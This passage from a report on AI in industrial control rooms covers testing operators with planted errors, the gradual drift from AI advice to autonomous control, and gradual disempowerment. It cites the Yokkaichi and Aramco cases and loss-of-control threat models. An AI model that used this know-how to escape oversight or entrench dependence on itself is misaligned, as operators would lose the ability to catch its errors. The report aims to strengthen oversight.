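At a real site, nobody has the second row of the table. The company can review the ten rejections and find that six were justified. It doesn't know that 24 of the accepted plans were wrong, because most of them may have caused no visible trouble. Engineers could check a random sample of accepted plans, but a sample of 100 would contain only two or three bad ones on average, too few for a useful estimate.

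### Planting errors in a simulator

An assessor can measure how often operators catch the AI's errors by planting errors in a simulator. The assessor replaces some of the AI's correct recommendations with wrong ones, records the changes, and counts how many of the wrong recommendations the operators reject. If they reject 8 out of 40, they catch about 20%. With only 40 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 35%, but even that range is far more informative than a 99% acceptance rate.

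It takes a lot of testing to show that supervision is good. Suppose a company wants to claim that its operators catch at least 90% of the AI's errors. If the true rate were exactly 90%, the chance of catching 29 planted errors in a row would be

$$0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$$

so it takes 29 errors without a single miss to support the claim with 95% confidence. If the assistant is normally wrong 3% of the time and the test keeps to that rate, 29 errors require about 970 recommendations, or nearly 50 sessions with 20 recommendations each. A company could gather that many over a year or two of ordinary simulator training.

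It is better to spread planted errors over many operators, without announcing them, in exercises that seem to be about something else, than to save time by planting ten in one afternoon. Operators who met ten errors in an afternoon would soon notice that something was wrong with the AI, and Manzey's results show that people who have recently seen a failure check much more carefully. The test would then measure the behavior of alert operators, when most operators in the plant will be unsuspecting. For this reason, the first planted error in a session is more informative than all the later ones. Even when the errors are spread out, operators know they are in a simulator and that someone is probably watching, so the measured rate is likely to be somewhat better than the real one.

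The kind of error matters as much as the number. A plan to disconnect the whole city is easy to reject, so the planted errors should resemble mistakes the model really makes, such as relying on a stuck sensor or an outdated map of the grid. In some trials the AI should give no warning while a line overloads, because a test with only wrong recommendations can't detect errors of omission. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports a related proposal from researchers who studied people using inaccurate AI. They suggest that companies test people and algorithms together when the AI performs well, moderately and poorly. Because a supervisor who rejects everything unusual is of limited use, the test should also include correct recommendations that look odd, like the cold winter water in Google's cooling system.

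A few crews should face the same faults without the AI, as 14 of Manzey's students did. If these crews find a fault that crews with the AI miss, the AI has weakened the supervision. If both groups miss a fault, it is hard to see, and the company needs better instruments more than better supervisors.

Inserting deliberate errors at a live plant would give more realistic results, but an error the operators missed could reach the equipment. Bye suggests what he calls a wild idea, a language model that gives good and bad advice in random order to keep operators active. This is worth trying in a simulator, but a working control room would need an independent block on every bad command, and operators might start to reject good advice in an emergency because they suspect another test.

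The result belongs in the plant's risk analysis. Under the usual assumption that an operator's response reduces risk tenfold, 3 of the assistant's 30 errors would get through. With a measured catch rate of 20%, 24 get through. The assistant is still formally giving advice, but operators approve four out of five of its mistakes, so the company should protect the line as if the assistant were sending those commands itself.

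## Detecting a gradual shift from advice to control

A test with planted errors measures how one crew works with one version of the AI. Two years later, the crew, the software and its limits may all have changed, while the utility's documents still describe the system as advisory. Each change may have been sensible, but perhaps nobody checked whether that description was still accurate.

### How advice turns into control

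Suppose a utility installs the grid assistant on the condition that operators approve every plan. At first they check each plan against their own screens, which takes about four minutes. The plans are nearly always good, so the operators gradually stop doing most of the checking. By the following winter a typical approval takes 15 seconds, even though no setting has changed.

Operators then complain, reasonably, that they spend their nights approving trivial plans, so the utility lets the assistant carry out, without approval, any plan that shifts less than 20 megawatts. The assistant now controls those shifts instead of advising on them. Unless the utility also limits the hourly total, twelve plans of 18 megawatts in an hour could shift 216 megawatts without anyone approving them.

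The arrangement works and the utility raises the limit. Each time, engineers compare the new figure with the current one, and an increase of 25% looks modest. Five of them triple the limit:

$$20 \times 1.25^5 \approx 61 \text{ megawatts}$$

Because the operators have so little to approve, the control room looks overstaffed at night, and the utility cuts the shift from two qualified operators to one. Nobody in the discussion remembers that the second operator was there to relieve a second overloaded line. New recruits rarely plan switching by hand. Finally, planners start running lines closer to their limits because the assistant relieves overloads so quickly. From then on, turning the assistant off means carrying less power or accepting more risk.

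The steps can come in a different order, and a company can stop at any of them. They are hard to see as a sequence because the evidence is spread over several departments:

| Step | Sign | Where it would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Approval becomes routine | Operators approve complicated plans as fast as simple ones and rarely edit any | Approval log, with times |
| Small actions become automatic | Commands from the AI with no approval before them | Command log and history of settings |
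| Limits widen | More automatic actions that the original limit would have blocked | History of limits, including those in the vendor's software |
| The company cuts staff | Fewer qualified people per shift, more alarms for each | Rosters, budgets and alarm logs |
| Manual skill fades | Slower drills, and operators who haven't run the process by hand for a year | Training and simulator records |
| The plant depends on the AI | Output or quality drops when the AI is off, and managers avoid switching it off | Production figures for those hours, maintenance schedules and sales contracts |

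None of these signs is conclusive alone. Approvals also get faster when operators gain experience or the vendor improves the display, and the only way to distinguish these causes from a shift to control is to test how many errors the operators catch.

### The chemical plant in Yokkaichi

Operators at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, first typed in an AI's suggestions, and the plant later let the AI move the valves itself. The plant uses a distillation column to separate butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Weather changes disturbed the column so much that conventional automation couldn't manage two of its valves, so operators set them by hand.

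In August 2020 the control-system vendor Yokogawa and JSR, the chemical company that then owned the plant, began a project to automate those valves with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, in this case on a simulator of the plant. The companies then compared the model's choices with past and live operating data and asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with them (Yokogawa, 2022). *"A world's first" is now routine*, Yokogawa's undated account based on interviews with the plant's staff, reports that operators entered the AI's valve positions themselves at this stage, so the AI was giving advice. From 17 January to 21 February 2022 the AI moved the valves itself, while people monitored it and basically never had to intervene.

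During those 35 days, operators phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was doing things with the valves that they hadn't thought of. They later became comfortable with it, and one member of staff put its reliability at 100%. Operators would sound equally comfortable whether a year of good results had given them fair reason to trust the AI or they had stopped checking it, so the interviews can't show which happened.

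JSR sold the business that ran the plant, and the business became ENEOS Materials in April 2022. The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had officially adopted the AI after almost a year of use. The AI had removed the need for manual inputs and used 40% less steam than manual control. Yokogawa also said the AI was robust enough that the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant. According to the later account, however, a new version of the model started in April 2022. Both can be true if the old model still worked and the engineers improved it anyway, but someone judging the evidence from that year would need to know which version produced it.

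The plant kept its existing safety interlocks, and staff said they could stop the AI and return to normal operation if things went wrong. But for these two valves, normal operation had meant experienced people adjusting them by hand. ENEOS Materials gave the retirement of such people as one of the pressures on the industry, and with the AI running the valves, those who remain can stop practising. The fallback may therefore get weaker every year, even though the written plan stays the same.

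Stopping the AI also means losing its savings. If it uses 60 units of steam where manual control used 100, going back to manual control raises steam use by two thirds. That increase is tolerable for an afternoon, but a manager might hesitate to accept it for a month.

Staff now want to hold the liquid level within about 2% of its target instead of 5%, and to use the AI in the polymerisation plant downstream. At a workshop for younger colleagues, people suggested more uses than the organiser had expected.

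The companies at Yokkaichi intended from the start to show that an AI could control the plant directly. The case is good evidence of how an AI's authority and its users' confidence can grow together, but not of a company drifting into automation without deciding to. Google also deliberately moved its data centre cooling from AI recommendations to direct AI control.

Yokogawa's 2022 announcement sorts plant AI into three types: AI that proposes setpoints to operators, AI that enters setpoints into existing automation, and AI that decides valve positions itself. It calls only the last type "autonomous control". In this report's terms, the column was under supervised automation if the people monitoring it could have stopped a bad valve movement in time. The vendor's types still help detect a shift, because moving from one to the next requires a technical change that should leave a trace in the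 control system.

### Gas plants, refineries and grid control rooms

The same technology has since spread to a larger site. Yokogawa (2025) reports that several coordinated AI agents directly control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The companies introduced the agents in three phases, optimising one section after another until the agents controlled the core process. In early results, the plant used 10 to 15% less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the acid gas) and about 5% less electricity, and operators intervened manually far less often. Fewer interventions are a benefit, as Yokogawa says, but they also give operators less practice.

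Refineries used software to change setpoints automatically long before they used machine learning. Advanced process control predicts how a process will respond and sends new targets to the ordinary control loops in real time. According to Yokogawa's 2022 account, experienced operators still have to interrupt this automation when, for instance, rain suddenly changes the temperature.

Replacing a refinery's control software with a learned optimiser may leave the type of control unchanged, since nobody approved the individual setpoints before either. However, if the optimiser can handle rain, operators no longer need to run the unit themselves when it rains, as they used to. The hours of manual operation per month may therefore be a better sign of a shift from advice to control than the date on which the AI first acted without approval.

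Power grids seem to be at an earlier stage. A tool like GridOptions leaves the choice of plan to operators. If logs showed that operators nearly always picked the top plan, that would be an early sign of a shift from advice to control.

Vendors now sell AI for both advice and control. Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents* (2026) covers agents that, according to the automation company Emerson, help operators resolve issues faster. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces a new version of the company's control system, which went on sale in November 2026 with AI functions as standard and support for "AI control". A plant can therefore acquire AI in a routine upgrade. Turning on a setting might then replace the kind of simulation and checking that took a year and a half at Yokkaichi. CISA advises companies to negotiate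 contracts that require vendors to disclose AI features and that specify when the company can disable them.

### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of whole societies in a similar way, without any AI seizing power. According to the paper, economies and states serve human interests for two reasons. People influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Economies and states also depend on human work and thought, so they would fail if they neglected people for long. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has lived in a society without it.

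If AI does most of the work, companies and governments no longer depend on people's labor, and people have less power to influence them deliberately. A strike has little force against a company that doesn't need the strikers. A government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, much like governments funded mainly by oil. This could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions faithfully.

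Kulveit and colleagues expect several pressures to increase reliance on AI. Companies that insist on close human oversight may lose to faster rivals. A company can copy an AI cheaply, whereas a person takes years to train, and employing people involves more regulation. They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop developing skills that they expect AI to take over. A utility that plans to hand switching to an assistant in two years has little reason to train operators in it now. On this view, operators' skills can start to fade before the assistant controls any breakers, and by the handover date the utility may have no alternative to it.

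The paper is about economies, cultures and states, so it applies to a control room only by analogy. Operators have deliberate control through the stop button. They also have influence because the company can't run the plant without them, so a manager has to take them seriously when they refuse to start a damaged pump. An AI that can run the plant alone takes away much of that influence, even if the stop button still works. But the example of one refinery is far from enough to support the paper's conclusion that humanity could end up permanently disempowered, or even extinct.

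Many small shifts can combine. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as an accumulation of minor disruptions that weaken a system until one critical event causes a catastrophe. On a power grid, ten neighbouring utilities might each cut their night staff because they use the same vendor's assistant. If only one utility lost the assistant, it could borrow help from the others. If the vendor's service failed everywhere during a storm, none of them would have help to lend.

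### How the International AI Safety Report treats loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" for something more dramatic, which ASIS International summarises as one or more AI systems operating beyond anyone's control in a way that is difficult or impossible to reverse. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is, and some call it implausible. According to the report, it is more likely if AI systems have goals that conflict with what their developers or users want. In February 2026, the report said that existing systems lacked the capabilities for a full loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. Models have advanced a good deal since then, so that judgement may not hold for the newest ones.

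A refinery that depends on its optimiser doesn't fit this description. The optimiser has no hostile goal, and anyone with the right login can switch it off, but the operators keep it on because the refinery can't run properly without it.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 covers parts of this problem under other headings. It treats reliance on AI as a risk to human autonomy. According to Computer Weekly, it warns that reliance can weaken critical thinking and memory and encourage automation bias. Under reliability, it warns that AI agents make it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A company that copied these headings into its own risk list could assign staff training to one department and system failures to another, leaving nobody responsible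 for noticing that the plant had come to depend on the AI.

### Reasons to doubt the gradual story

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for considering only feedback that makes matters worse. People also interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist, so a society is unlikely to slide towards disaster without serious opposition. The nervous phone calls at Yokkaichi were a small example of such resistance, and a union that fights cuts to the night shift would be a larger one.

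This is a good argument against treating the outcome as inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and stop the process, but argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture. Neither paper measures how strong the resistance would be. Inside a company, resistance depends partly on information, because operators can't object to a wider limit if they don't know about it.

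Companies also keep their legal authority over the AI, unlike the people in the most extreme scenarios. A refinery can remove its optimiser at any time, and American pipeline and nuclear rules still require qualified people. But that authority is much less useful if nobody on the night shift can run the unit by hand.

The claim that competition punishes careful companies is weaker for infrastructure than for most businesses. Many grid companies have no direct competitors, and a refinery that explodes loses far more than an optimiser can save. The trouble is that savings arrive every month and disasters are rare. Suppose an optimiser saves a refinery $1 million a year but raises the frequency of a $1 billion accident from once in 2,000 years to once in 400:

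$$(0.0025 - 0.0005) \times \$1\,000\text{ million} = \$2 \text{ million per year}$$

On average the refinery loses $1 million a year on the deal. Yet it has about a 97.5% chance of going ten years without the accident, in which case its managers would probably consider the optimiser a success. Competition rewards reliability only where someone can see it, which is one reason for regulators and insurers to check demand rates and drill results as well as accidents.

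The most serious objection is that the evidence from infrastructure is limited. At Yokkaichi the AI controls two valves on one column, and the accounts come from the vendor and its customer. Aramco was still evaluating its agents when Yokogawa announced the results. Neither case includes a measurement of operators' manual skill before and after the AI was introduced. The steps described above are therefore a plausible account of what can go wrong, but nobody knows how often it happens. This is a poor basis for banning AI from control rooms, but it is enough to justify checking the logs and rosters, which most companies already keep.

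### When to classify the system again

Process plants already have a procedure that could catch many of these changes. OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, requires companies that handle highly hazardous chemicals to follow a written procedure before they change a process's technology, equipment or operating procedures. The procedure must address the technical reason for the change, its effect on safety, how long it will last and who can authorise it. A company could add one question to this procedure: compared with the last classification, does the change affect what the AI can do or who could stop it? If so, someone would reclassify the affected functions before the change takes effect.

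The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning a part that meets the same design specification. A new version of a model shouldn't count as one merely because the product's name is the same. These changes should all trigger a new classification:

- The AI gains permission to write to equipment, or the company removes an approval step or lets it time out.
- A limit rises 25% above its value at the last full classification.
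- The vendor or the company retrains the model, replaces it or switches on new AI functions.
- Someone connects the AI's output to other software that can act on it.
- A shift loses a qualified operator, or one supervisor takes on more units.
- Engineers change the fallback, an independent cut-off or a sensor that operators use to check the AI.
- The plant starts to run closer to its limits, which leaves less time to intervene.

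The 25% figure is a judgement, and a dangerous process may need a lower one. Measuring from the last full classification, instead of the last adjustment, matters more than the exact figure. The grid assistant's first increase would then have triggered a review, and so would a series of smaller ones.

Temporary permissions need an expiry date. If the utility lets the assistant act alone during a storm, that permission should lapse when the storm ends unless someone renews it.

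Change management starts when somebody requests a change, so it misses gradual shifts such as approval times falling from four minutes to 15 seconds. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. A plant could keep similar monthly figures on the share of commands that no person approved, the typical approval time and the hours of manual operation. A large change in any of these should also trigger a review, as should a drill in which operators take longer than the process allows. Even if neither happens, a yearly comparison of current operation with the original approval is worthwhile.

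Kulveit and colleagues warn that limits on AI will mostly be stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. For the same reason, if a review holds up every minor software patch for three months, engineers will learn to describe changes as minor. The first question should take a few minutes to answer, and only changes that affect control should get the full assessment.

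### How often to practise without the AI

No single practice interval suits every plant. American pipeline companies must test their communication plan for manual operation once a year, but that doesn't show that yearly practice is enough to keep a difficult skill.

A better way is to measure how fast the skill fades. In the earlier example, operators took 12 minutes to relieve an overloaded line and had 15. Suppose crews who haven't practised for four months need 14 minutes. At that rate, half a minute a month, they would use up the three-minute margin after six months without practice. Practising every three months would leave some room for slow crews and difficult nights. Skill may not fade at a steady rate, so the utility should repeat the measurement.

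The interval has to apply to each crew. If the utility has five crews and holds one exercise a quarter, each crew practises once every 15 months. Quarterly practice for every crew takes 20 exercises a year, and the utility should include their cost in the business case for the AI.

Exercises should include the conditions that make the task hard, such as a sudden downpour at Yokkaichi. CISA suggests training staff to check an AI's output by other means, including separate temperature or vibration sensors and their own senses. Staff can do most of this on a simulator. Where it is safe, they can also occasionally switch off the AI at the real plant for a planned hour to see what the plant loses without it.

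If crews still can't run a function in time after regular practice, the company should stop listing them as the fallback. It then needs either a simpler automatic controller that can take over or a process that stays safe when the AI stops.

### What to write down

The record for each function can fit on a page, with the situation at approval next to the current one. For the grid assistant it might look like this:

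| Entry | At approval | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Plans it carries out without approval | None | Up to 61 megawatts |
| Commands that nobody approved | 0% | 70% |
| Typical time to approve a plan | 4 minutes | 15 seconds |
| Qualified operators at night | 2 | 1 |
| Slowest drill without the assistant (limit: 15 minutes) | 12 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Effect of switching it off | None | Three lines must carry less power |
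| Type of control, smaller plans | Advice | Autonomous control |
| Type of control, larger plans | Advice | Advice, subject to a new test with planted errors |

The smaller plans count as autonomous control because, if one overloaded a line, the slowest crew would now be two minutes too late to correct it. A utility that looked only at its settings would probably have called these plans supervised automation.

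The page should also record the model version, who authorised each change and why, and the date of the next review. CISA recommends an inventory of AI components and of other components that rely on them. Such an inventory would show, for example, that the planners' software now depends on the assistant running. Someone other than the manager whose budget benefits from a smaller night shift should sign the classification.
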